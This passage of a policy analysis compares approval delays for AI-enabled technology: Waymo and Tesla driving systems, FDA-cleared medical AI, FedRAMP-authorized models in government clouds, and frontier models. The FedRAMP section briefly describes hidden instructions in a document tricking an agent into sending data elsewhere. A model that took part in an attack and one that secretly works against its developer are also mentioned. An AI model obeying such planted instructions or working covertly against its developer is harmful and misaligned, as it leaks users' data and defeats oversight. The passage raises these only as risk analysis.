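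Staged release relies on the probability of an accident per mile staying constant, but a new version of the system or a new city can change it. The public must also accept some risk at the start, when the evidence is weakest. Strict approval before release doesn't eliminate that risk. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a reminder that even a thorough assessment can be badly wrong, so companies could release even an approved system gradually. Regulators of medical software have tried to handle updates by approving a plan for future changes in advance.

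### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's expansion is a large-scale staged release with good results. Over its 271 million driverless miles, it had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, and these make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

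Waymo takes its human crash figures from police reports in the same cities. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, but this omission probably does not bias that comparison in Waymo's favor.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used federal crash reports that outsiders can check. The choice of benchmark makes some difference. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so the reduction is 90% there and 71% in Phoenix. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. However, even if the true human rate for serious crashes were half of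 Waymo's estimate, the figures would still be 3 for Waymo and 29 for human drivers.

It is much less clear how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths, which its main comparison counts together with serious injuries. At the national rate in RAND's study, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, too few for a precise comparison. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

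An earlier Waymo study covered 56.7 million miles and found a 92% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians and a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections. The current figures, which cover almost five times as many miles, are 93% and 96%. The reductions have held up while Waymo changed its software and the cities it operates in, which supports giving new versions of the software some credit for the record of old ones. The totals are weaker evidence about any single version, because a bad one that ran for two weeks would barely change them.

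If regulators had demanded RAND's 275 million miles before allowing passengers, Waymo could hardly have begun. By its own benchmark, its cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The number actually prevented is probably smaller, since taxis also drive empty between rides and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, but the requirement would still have led to more injuries.

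### Tesla's supervised system in the United States and Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes in cities and on highways, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. The two regimes treated it very differently.

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which barely cover driving software, so Tesla could release the system without prior approval. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards and press for a recall. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because the software could drive through stop signs without fully stopping, and fixed the problem with a software update.

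In Europe, an authority has to approve the system first. One country's approval does not automatically apply everywhere. For new technology like this, the other member states can accept that approval individually or vote on one for the whole EU.

| Date | Event | Time since first US release |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Tesla gives the city-driving software to a small group of US owners | – |
| November 2022 | Tesla offers it to all North American buyers | 2 years 1 month |
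| March 2024 | Tesla stops calling it a beta version | 3 years 5 months |
| September 2024 | A UN regulation for this class of system takes effect | 3 years 11 months |
| By end of April 2026 | The Netherlands approves it | About 5 years 6 months |
| November 2026 | 12 of the 27 EU countries support it | 6 years 1 month |

Dutch owners thus waited about five and a half years after the first American testers, but only about two years after Tesla considered the software finished enough to drop the "beta" label. The first three and a half years were largely development time. Missing rules also delayed the system, as they did multicore processors, because European authorities had no regulation written for it until September 2024. Tesla could have asked earlier for an EU exemption for new technology, though it would have had to defend software it still called a beta. The last year and a half includes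 Tesla's preparation and the Dutch review. Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026), so outsiders can't easily tell how long each step took or how strong the evidence was.

Since then, the delay has come from disagreement among governments. By June, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed the Netherlands, although Tesla still had to pass some tests in Belgium (Shahan, 2026, *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*). In October, Germany's transport minister backed quick approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Prior (2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*) counted 12 countries in favour in late November, three fewer than Tesla needs. The vote may take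 place on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road safety group.

ETSC opposed a quick decision in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), objecting that a committee could allow hands-off driving across Europe in a private meeting, based on a single national approval. The objection has some merit, since the other governments are relying on a review that the public cannot inspect. Publishing the Dutch file would be a better remedy than repeating the whole review in 27 countries, which would add years without necessarily adding evidence.

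The approval process has already changed the product. Until November, the European software could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that the Dutch authority then approved changes that Tesla had requested, including cutting this margin to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the maximum speed fell from 75 to 55 km/h. Tesla probably requested the changes to win votes, and it offered to rename the system for similar reasons. But the Dutch authority had previously approved the 50% margin, so approval before release did not guarantee strict rules.

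### Did waiting prevent harm?

No result for supervised systems is as informative as Waymo's. Tesla has promoted its own crash data to support EU approval, and *FSD Supervised in Europa* (Machnig, 2026) contrasts this campaign with fatal crashes in the United States. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation that found the evidence was weaker than Tesla claimed. Neither a few fatal crashes nor a low crash rate shows whether the system is safer than a human driver. Drivers choose when to switch the system on and often prevent its mistakes from becoming crashes, so the results measure the software and the driver together, on the roads where drivers trust the software most.

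Drivers may also stop paying attention. Popa reports that people filmed 43 US Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, and that a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The videos show that the monitoring can fail but not how often, because nobody knows how many drivers stayed awake.

European owners mostly kept using the simpler driver assistance that authorities had already approved, or drove themselves. They had little opportunity to switch to the unapproved version because Tesla controls which cars can run the software. The harm or benefit of the wait therefore depends almost entirely on how the same driver performs with and without the new system.

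Suppose Europeans would have driven a billion miles with the system during the wait. At the 2013 US death rate, human drivers would have caused about 11 deaths over that distance. If the system was 20% safer than human drivers, the wait led to about two more deaths, and if it was 20% more dangerous, the wait prevented about two. By RAND's calculation, a billion miles would produce too few deaths to show which case was true.

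Counting serious injuries could settle the question much sooner. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, a billion miles would include about 210 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, enough to measure the rate to within about 14%. European governments could ask Tesla for the rate of such crashes in its American fleet and a comparison rate for drivers on the same roads. American roads differ from European ones, so the result would not transfer perfectly, but it would be stronger evidence than any made public so far.

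## Medical AI

Medical AI products face strict rules, but substitutes are easy to access. A doctor can open a general chatbot in any browser and ask about a patient, whereas European drivers could not install Tesla's American software before it was approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 AI-enabled devices on its list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA has introduced a form of incremental credit that suits machine learning unusually well.

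### Routes to market and locked algorithms

Most software devices reach the US market through a 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the 1,247 AI devices on an earlier version of FDA's list, 96% used this route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The review times below come from Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy's count of the 86 AI devices that FDA authorized between April and June.

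| Route | When it applies | FDA's review time |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional 510(k) | A similar device is already on sale | Median 170.5 days |
| Special 510(k) | The maker changes its own cleared device in a way that is easy to check | Median 29 days |
| De Novo | The device is new but not high-risk | 328 and 485 days (two devices) |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | None that quarter |

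These times don't include the months or years a company spends collecting evidence. Still, five and a half months is short compared with the year or more that encryption modules have waited for the government's part of validation.

FDA clears a specific version of a device. A neural network that kept learning from each new patient would soon differ from the version whose accuracy the maker had measured. Makers of early AI devices therefore froze the network's parameters before submitting it, and most still do, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release. The maker can retrain this "locked" algorithm in the laboratory, but has to go back to FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

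Even a locked network may become less accurate if a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat different patients. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events misses this slow decline because makers don't have to report it.

### Approving changes in advance

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers improve their devices without a new submission each time. The maker writes a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. Congress later gave these plans a legal basis. The FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

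In a plan, the maker describes each change it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks for patients. Once FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it. If the maker departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it needs a new clearance. Selling the device without one is illegal, as FDA (2025) warned the maker of an insulin app.

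Avionics suppliers get credit for the parts they leave unchanged, but retraining a network may change every part. A change control plan relies instead on running the same test on each retrained network. If the regulator trusts that test to detect a worse network, it doesn't need to know which parameters changed.

### Fibresolve's plan, step by step

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that they can easily confuse with some 200 other diseases. When scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which can be dangerous. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024 through the De Novo route and approved a change control plan with it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maker, Imvaria,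 which employs several of the researchers, used the plan.

The first version used only the CT images. For the second, Imvaria added another network, a vision transformer, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The software combines the outputs of the old and new networks. If the lung capacity is missing, it uses the first version instead.

The plan set these conditions for the update:

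- Imvaria had to keep the patients used for training separate from those used for the final test.
- The new version had to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of the others whom it correctly rules out.
- Imvaria had to show with 95% confidence that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.
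- It also had to compare the versions in subgroups, such as older patients, before release.

Imvaria tested both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorization. Of these, 83 had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

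The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. The totals imply that version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on two. Ten disagreements are too few to show that version 2 is better, but the plan only required evidence that it was not much worse. The estimated change in sensitivity was between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 9.1, well inside the limit.

The limit is loose enough, however, that an update missing about four more of the 83 patients could probably also have passed. A series of such updates could seriously degrade the system if Imvaria compared each one only with its predecessor. Comparing the update with the version FDA originally authorized, as Imvaria did here, guards against this. Reusing the same 300 patients avoids a new clinical study, but it becomes riskier with each update, because a company that tries many versions on one test set will eventually find one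 that does well partly by luck.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that bringing such improvements to patients could previously take years. The saving in review time is probably smaller, because at the current median FDA would have taken about half a year to review a traditional 510(k) for the update. Agreeing on the test in advance may save more time, because Imvaria knew before it started that FDA would accept the test.

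### Why few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity but could not identify what was holding companies back. Plans have since become more common. Innolitics found them mentioned for 12 of the 86 devices authorized in the second quarter of 2026, about 14%.

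Part of the explanation may be that FDA already handles many changes quickly. Suppose a company releases a new version once a year. Counting only FDA's review, the formula for average lag puts its customers about 12 months behind with traditional 510(k)s, 7 months with special ones, and 6 months with a plan. The plan is therefore only one month better than the special route. It becomes much more valuable if the company also releases updates more often, since with four a year the average lag would fall to six weeks.

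Special 510(k)s can also cover substantial changes. Innolitics counted 12 Special 510(k)s in the same quarter, and in one of them the Korean company Lunit changed the model in its mammography software. A plan also has to describe changes that the company may not make for years. Of the 12 submissions that mentioned a plan, 11 went through the slower traditional route.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examines the 34 radiology AI devices with such plans up to April 2026. Most of the planned changes involve retraining on more data, supporting more equipment, or optimising the algorithm. A plan can even cover a different type of model if the maker specifies it in advance, as with Fibresolve's new network. But FDA's guidance does not allow unrestricted model replacement, continuous learning without supervision, or new medical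 uses, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

### Has FDA authorized a language model?

In September 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized any device with generative AI. That was almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. Yet one cleared device, an app called UpDoc, probably contains a large language model.

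UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor enters the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing the dose. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or talking to the app, which then uses the doctor's rules to calculate the next dose. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later as equivalent to an older dose calculator that patients can't converse with.

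In June 2026 UpDoc announced that its FDA-cleared product used language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that UpDoc was reported in 2024 to use GPT-4 and Google models, but that FDA's public documents name no model. When the article appeared, it was not yet certain whether the announcement referred to the device cleared in December.

The department may count only devices whose medical function is generative. In UpDoc, the language model seems to handle the conversation, while ordinary software calculates the dose. This split prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the model can still pass on a wrong number. If a patient says 118 and the model records 180, the software will apply the doctor's rules correctly to the wrong reading.

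FDA has probably cleared a device that contains a language model, but none that relies on one for medical judgment. If UpDoc still used GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, the model was two years and nine months old when FDA cleared UpDoc. FDA's review took less than three months of that time.

Foundation models have also reached the clinic in software that generates no text. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September FDA cleared software derived from such a model. It finds and marks lung nodules and other abnormalities on chest X-rays, a familiar task with established tests. A system that writes a whole radiology report can be wrong in many more ways. Harrison.ai, which is developing one, received a breakthrough designation in late November, according to its announcement (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*,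 2026). The designation gives the company closer contact with FDA's reviewers but does not allow it to sell the product.

UpDoc also has a change control plan. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists five kinds of change it covers, such as new languages, new insulin products and new ways of entering data. Every update must pass all the automated tests and leave the dose calculation predictable. Replacing the language model is not on the list, so the company would have to judge whether a replacement could significantly affect safety and, if so, apply for a new clearance.

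A supplier could force this decision on the company by withdrawing or changing a cloud-based model. FDA raised the problem in an August 2026 discussion paper. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one possible answer, in which the device maker repeats the original benchmark tests after each change, perhaps under a change control plan. FDA also suggested that model developers could give it confidential information about their models, including promises to announce updates. None of this is policy yet, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

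### What companies can sell without clearance

By law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it advises a health professional who can check the reasons for its advice and does not analyse medical images or signals. In January 2026 FDA interpreted this exemption more broadly. It had previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, but now generally does not regulate it as one if only one option makes medical sense. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes a Harvard researcher who saw two reversals of the 2022 policy that could help language models in radiology.

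This exemption helps patients less because it covers only advice to professionals. Wellness products have a separate exemption. In 2024 the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness tips, and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

Radiologists can already buy software that drafts reports. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, takes findings from other AI models and inserts them into the radiologist's templates (Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026)). The same month, DeepHealth launched a product that writes the "impression", the summary at the end of a report (Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026)). If these functions use generative AI, by the department's account they went on sale without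 FDA authorization. That may be legal, since software that works from written findings does not have to analyse the image itself.

Suppliers are shifting to other uses, much as Daedalean turned to military customers. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies choose administrative work and wait for clearer rules because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". So hospitals get the newest models first for paperwork, where mistakes usually do less harm than a wrong diagnosis, although a wrong summary can mislead the next doctor.

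In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA is letting a few companies collect data from real patients without prior authorization. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

### Why clinicians and patients use unapproved AI

In early 2024, Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners through a website for doctors. One in five said they used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT in clinical practice. Of those, 29% used them to write documents after appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. Doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, and use has probably grown since.

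The two uses seem to have different causes. A doctor who wanted a general diagnostic assistant based on a language model would have struggled to find an approved one, so the lack of approved products may explain some of the use for diagnosis. But only about one in twenty of all the doctors surveyed used a chatbot this way, and some of them would probably have done so even if an approved product existed, because a chatbot is free and needs no agreement with a hospital's IT department.

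Delay explains even less for AI note-taking tools, which record a consultation and write it up. In 2025 NHS England, which runs England's health service, warned that tools that did not meet its standards were widely used. Under its guidance, tools that summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices and should have at least class I registration, the lowest level. Manufacturers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves, without a long review by a regulator. Clinics that used unregistered tools were probably attracted by price or convenience, or didn't know the rules. Faster certification would have done little to stop them, but checks by the purchasing organisation might have.

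Patients also turn to chatbots for mental health support. In 2025 a researcher told the FDA's advisers that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had done so, and that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. Patients have no authorized generative product to use instead. But therapy is expensive and waiting lists are long, so many of these people might otherwise have had no help. The critics' argument depends on how many people would switch to an approved product, and none of these figures shows that.

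### Does clearance predict performance?

If cleared devices work no better than others, users lose little by ignoring clearance. Fibresolve shows why outside evidence is worth having. The first version had a sensitivity of 67% on the company's development data, but in the study for the FDA it identified only 41% of patients with the disease, or 55% with the thin-slice scans it is meant for. Clearance did not guarantee high accuracy, though, because the target was only 30%. Both versions found fewer than one in eight cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good.

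Many other devices have less evidence behind them. A 510(k) does not generally require a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start. FDA's summary for UpDoc lists no clinical study, only software checks and tests of whether people could use the app safely. The lack of a study is less worrying because the doctor sets the dosing rules and Innolitics traces the product back to a randomised trial of an earlier voice-based system. But that trial ended in December 2022, so it could not have tested how reliably a newer language model records what patients say.

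The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes a study of recalls among 950 AI devices authorized up to November 2024. Sixty devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests that the review missed problems that soon became apparent in use.

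A recall rate of 6% does not show that clearance is useless. Recalls range from minor corrections to dangerous faults, and some of the other 94% of devices may have unnoticed faults. Most importantly, unapproved tools have no comparable record. When a chatbot misleads a doctor, no recall follows, and the developer may never hear about it.

The early recalls support an idea in FDA's discussion paper, where the agency asks whether to accept more uncertainty before approving generative devices and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat benchmark tests regularly and have clinicians review samples of real conversations. Innolitics, which advises device makers and would like a lighter review, argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. This approach would also shorten the lag, since companies could start selling sooner.

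But patients would bear more of the risk at the start, as with the staged release of automated cars, and monitoring is currently weak. The public summaries of change control plans for radiology devices included no continuous monitoring of performance and no threshold at which a decline would trigger retraining. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". If FDA wants to approve devices on less evidence, it will first have to make companies collect and report the evidence that is missing now.

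## AI services in US government clouds

US officials often have an approved version of an AI model to wait for, unlike doctors who ask ChatGPT for a diagnosis. Companies sell the same model to the public and, sometimes months later, in a cloud that the government has authorized. The time between the two releases directly measures the capability lag.

### What an authorization covers

Before a federal agency uses a cloud service, one of its officials has to sign an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining security risk. Under FedRAMP, the cloud provider documents its security measures, an independent assessor tests them, and other agencies can reuse the evidence instead of repeating the review. The requirements depend on how much damage a breach could do. The levels, formerly Low, Moderate and High, are now called Class B, C and D. The Defense Department adds its own requirements,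 sorted by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, while Secret and Top Secret data belong in clouds with no connection to the internet.

All these checks concern the service that runs the model. FedRAMP covers areas such as staff training, secure configuration, encryption modules and how the company handles vulnerabilities. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a separate government cloud called GovCloud, where US citizens operate the computers and neither AWS nor the model's developer can read users' prompts. None of this shows whether the model's answers are right. Government testing of models before their public release is a separate process.

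A FedRAMP authorization depends little on the model. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through the company's authorized service in August 2026, weeks after one of the models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. The attack gave FedRAMP no obvious reason to withdraw the authorization, which had never covered how a model behaves.

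An authorization can be weak evidence of security. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP's reviewers could not vouch for one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products. For years, the company had failed to explain fully how it protects data moving between servers. FedRAMP authorized the product anyway, so agencies that had waited for the decision got little assurance from it.

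### Six models, from release to government cloud

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024) announced its availability in GovCloud four months later. Agencies that needed FedRAMP High had to wait longer for that approval, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced on 23 May 2025, the day after Anthropic released Claude 4.

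A dash in the table marks a date that the companies' announcements do not give. GPT-5.2's government date is for Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and the other government dates are for GovCloud.

| Model | Commercial release | Hosted in a government cloud | Gap | Approved at FedRAMP High | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 18 April 2024 | – | – | 23 May 2025 | 13 months |
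| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 4.4 months | 23 May 2025 | 11 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 4.5 months | By 10 July 2025 | 4.5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 1.4 months | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 1.2 months | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | None | – | – |

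At the current rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an 11-month gap equals about 13 points, and a 1.4-month gap equals less than 2.

Authorization took nearly seven months of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's eleven-month wait. Customers reach the models through AWS's Bedrock service, which had held a High authorization since August 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024). So most of the wait was for permission to add models to a service FedRAMP had already approved. By 2026 this step was much shorter. AWS began hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in GovCloud in the second half of May, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced its approval about a month later, on 25 June.

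Authorization probably does not explain the four months before AWS hosted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because AWS could host a model before it was authorized. Limited hardware or weak demand is a more likely cause. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AWS announced hosting and authorization together, so the dates don't show which step took longer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence of a capacity problem. It reached GovCloud within six weeks, but a government customer could by default process only 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per minute. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026) announced on 12 February that the default limit had risen to 5 million, the same as in the commercial cloud. An agency that wanted to run the model on a large scale thus waited four and a half months, as long as the whole gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

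Demand can shorten the gap too. Microsoft put GPT-5.2 into its Secret and Top Secret clouds after only five weeks, and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) says customers' requests sped up the release. Azure Government, Microsoft's less restricted government cloud, may have been further behind than the classified clouds. An undated list from Microsoft gives GPT-5.1 as the newest OpenAI model there, while a similar list for Microsoft's commercial cloud includes GPT-5.5. If both lists were current on the same day, Azure Government was about five months behind the commercial cloud.

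The gap depends partly on the supplier. Agencies could use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's own service by 4 August 2026, but it did not reach Azure Government until 9 September, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

At AWS, the delay between commercial release and GovCloud hosting has almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on sale to commercial customers on 28 May and 30 June 2026, according to Amazon, and each reached GovCloud within about a month. Claude Fable 5.1 then arrived in both clouds on the same day. But AWS (2026) does not mention FedRAMP approval in its announcement of Fable 5.1 for GovCloud, and AWS lists hosting and certification separately, so an agency that needs a certified model may have waited longer than the table suggests.

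### Before and after FedRAMP 20x

By its own account, FedRAMP was in crisis when fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024. FedRAMP (2025) reports that final authorization was taking more than a year, sometimes almost two, and that nearly 90 services were waiting for it. A newcomer with an agency sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. FedRAMP had averaged fewer than 50 authorizations a year over the previous five years.

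FedRAMP then moved nearly all its staff to the backlog. By the end of the fiscal year it had cleared the backlog, completed 144 authorizations and cut the final review to less than 30 days. The review got faster partly because reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk and only checked that agencies had enough information to judge the risk themselves. The 30-day figure excludes the company's preparation and the independent assessment, so comparing it with the earlier two to three years would be misleading.

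FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, is a more fundamental change. Companies show that they are secure with measurements that software can check, rather than with long written descriptions, and they no longer need a sponsor. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a priority track for AI chatbots that federal staff would use routinely. According to GSA (2025), a company had to be able to meet the requirements for a pilot authorization within two months of qualifying.

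The first authorizations took longer than planned. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on FedRAMP's priority list, with authorization at the Low level planned for early November. A government shutdown then kept FedRAMP from meeting companies for six weeks. At the end of December, GSA (2025) expected to complete the first three AI authorizations in January. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform were authorized at the stricter Moderate level. This was eight months after the track opened, which is a long time in AI but much faster than the old process.

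*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun certification under 20x by November 2026. The search company Perplexity had just become the first to earn a Class C certificate under the final rules rather than the pilot rules. Agencies could already use Claude before Anthropic earned its own certificate, because AWS offered it in GovCloud. One authorized platform can give agencies access to models from several developers.

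It is unclear how much money the reform has saved, because FedRAMP's accounts of it include times but no dollar figures. FedRAMP does say that the old rules pushed companies to build separate versions for the government, which it calls "less effective, lower quality, and more expensive" than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a separate government version. Officials who followed the rules therefore often got a worse product as well as a later one, so release dates alone understate the lag.

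### Adding a model to an approved service

Under the old rules, a company needed the government's permission before making a significant change to an authorized service. In 2023 an industry group, the Business Software Alliance, told the government that getting permission often took 4 to 12 months. At that pace, a new model could be out of date before agencies were allowed to use it.

In February 2026, FedRAMP began to let cloud companies in general notify their customers instead, as FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains. The current rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), distinguish between two cases that matter for AI:

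- Adding a model to an approved AI service is an "adaptive" change if it does not expose federal data to new services. The company makes the change first and reports it within 10 business days of finishing.
- Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as training on that data, is a "transformative" change. The company has to announce it at least 30 business days in advance.

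Neither case normally requires approval, so the time-to-certify for an ordinary new model falls to zero. FedRAMP can still require approval if a company has agreed to a plan for correcting problems.

This is very generous incremental credit. FedRAMP treats security patches for encryption modules in a similar way, but a patch usually changes little code, while a new model may behave differently in every conversation. The maker of Fibresolve had to test its new network on 300 patients before release. FedRAMP requires a company deploying a new model to verify that the service still works and is securely configured, but does not require a comparable test of the model.

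The rules make sense if the model is a replaceable part whose behaviour cannot weaken the security around it. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that only returns text to the person who asked, but less so for an agent that can open files and run programs. An attacker might hide instructions in a document to trick the agent into sending data elsewhere. Some models resist such tricks better than others, so replacing the model can change the security of the service even if nothing else changes. This concern is already practical, because Microsoft introduced its agent service to Azure Government on the same day as GPT-5.6.

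### What officials did while they waited

Some government bodies restricted public AI tools because they were worried about the security of their data. The US Space Force paused the use of web-based generative AI in September 2023, and the House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024.

Others built substitutes. In June 2024, 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, the Air Force opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the military's unclassified network. In April 2025, the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its own network, again over data security.

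These decisions are weak evidence of displacement. A ban shows that managers feared unapproved use, but not how common it was or whether staff continued it on their own phones. NIPRGPT shows that staff wanted a chatbot, but using it was within the rules. Without it, some might have put government data into a public chatbot, and others might have used no AI.

FedRAMP's records cannot show whether faster authorization has reduced unapproved use. In a statement quoted by Will, FedRAMP says that agencies already use pilot-certified products widely, but that it lacks the data to demonstrate this. Even complete figures on that use would not show whether unapproved use had fallen, because an official can use an approved chatbot at work and a public one at home for the same report.

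An agency could learn more from its own network logs by comparing visits to public chatbots before and after it introduced an authorized one. It would have to leave the public sites unblocked, or it could not separate the effect of the new tool from the effect of the ban. The logs would also not include visits from private phones. If many visits continued even though the authorized service offered the same model, the capability lag could not be the main reason. Low usage limits, missing features, or staff without accounts would be more likely explanations.

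## Frontier AI models

FedRAMP checks the service that runs a model, not how the model behaves. High assurance for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) would require strong evidence about its behaviour, for example that it won't help someone build a biological weapon or secretly work against its developer. Formal proofs cover only narrow properties of small networks, and testing alone cannot show that very rare failures are rare enough.

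No authority has accepted another method either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. It offers to help developers establish best practice that could "later inform formal technical standards". Aviation, by contrast, already has a draft standard for neural networks, though it is late.

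### Greenblatt's argument

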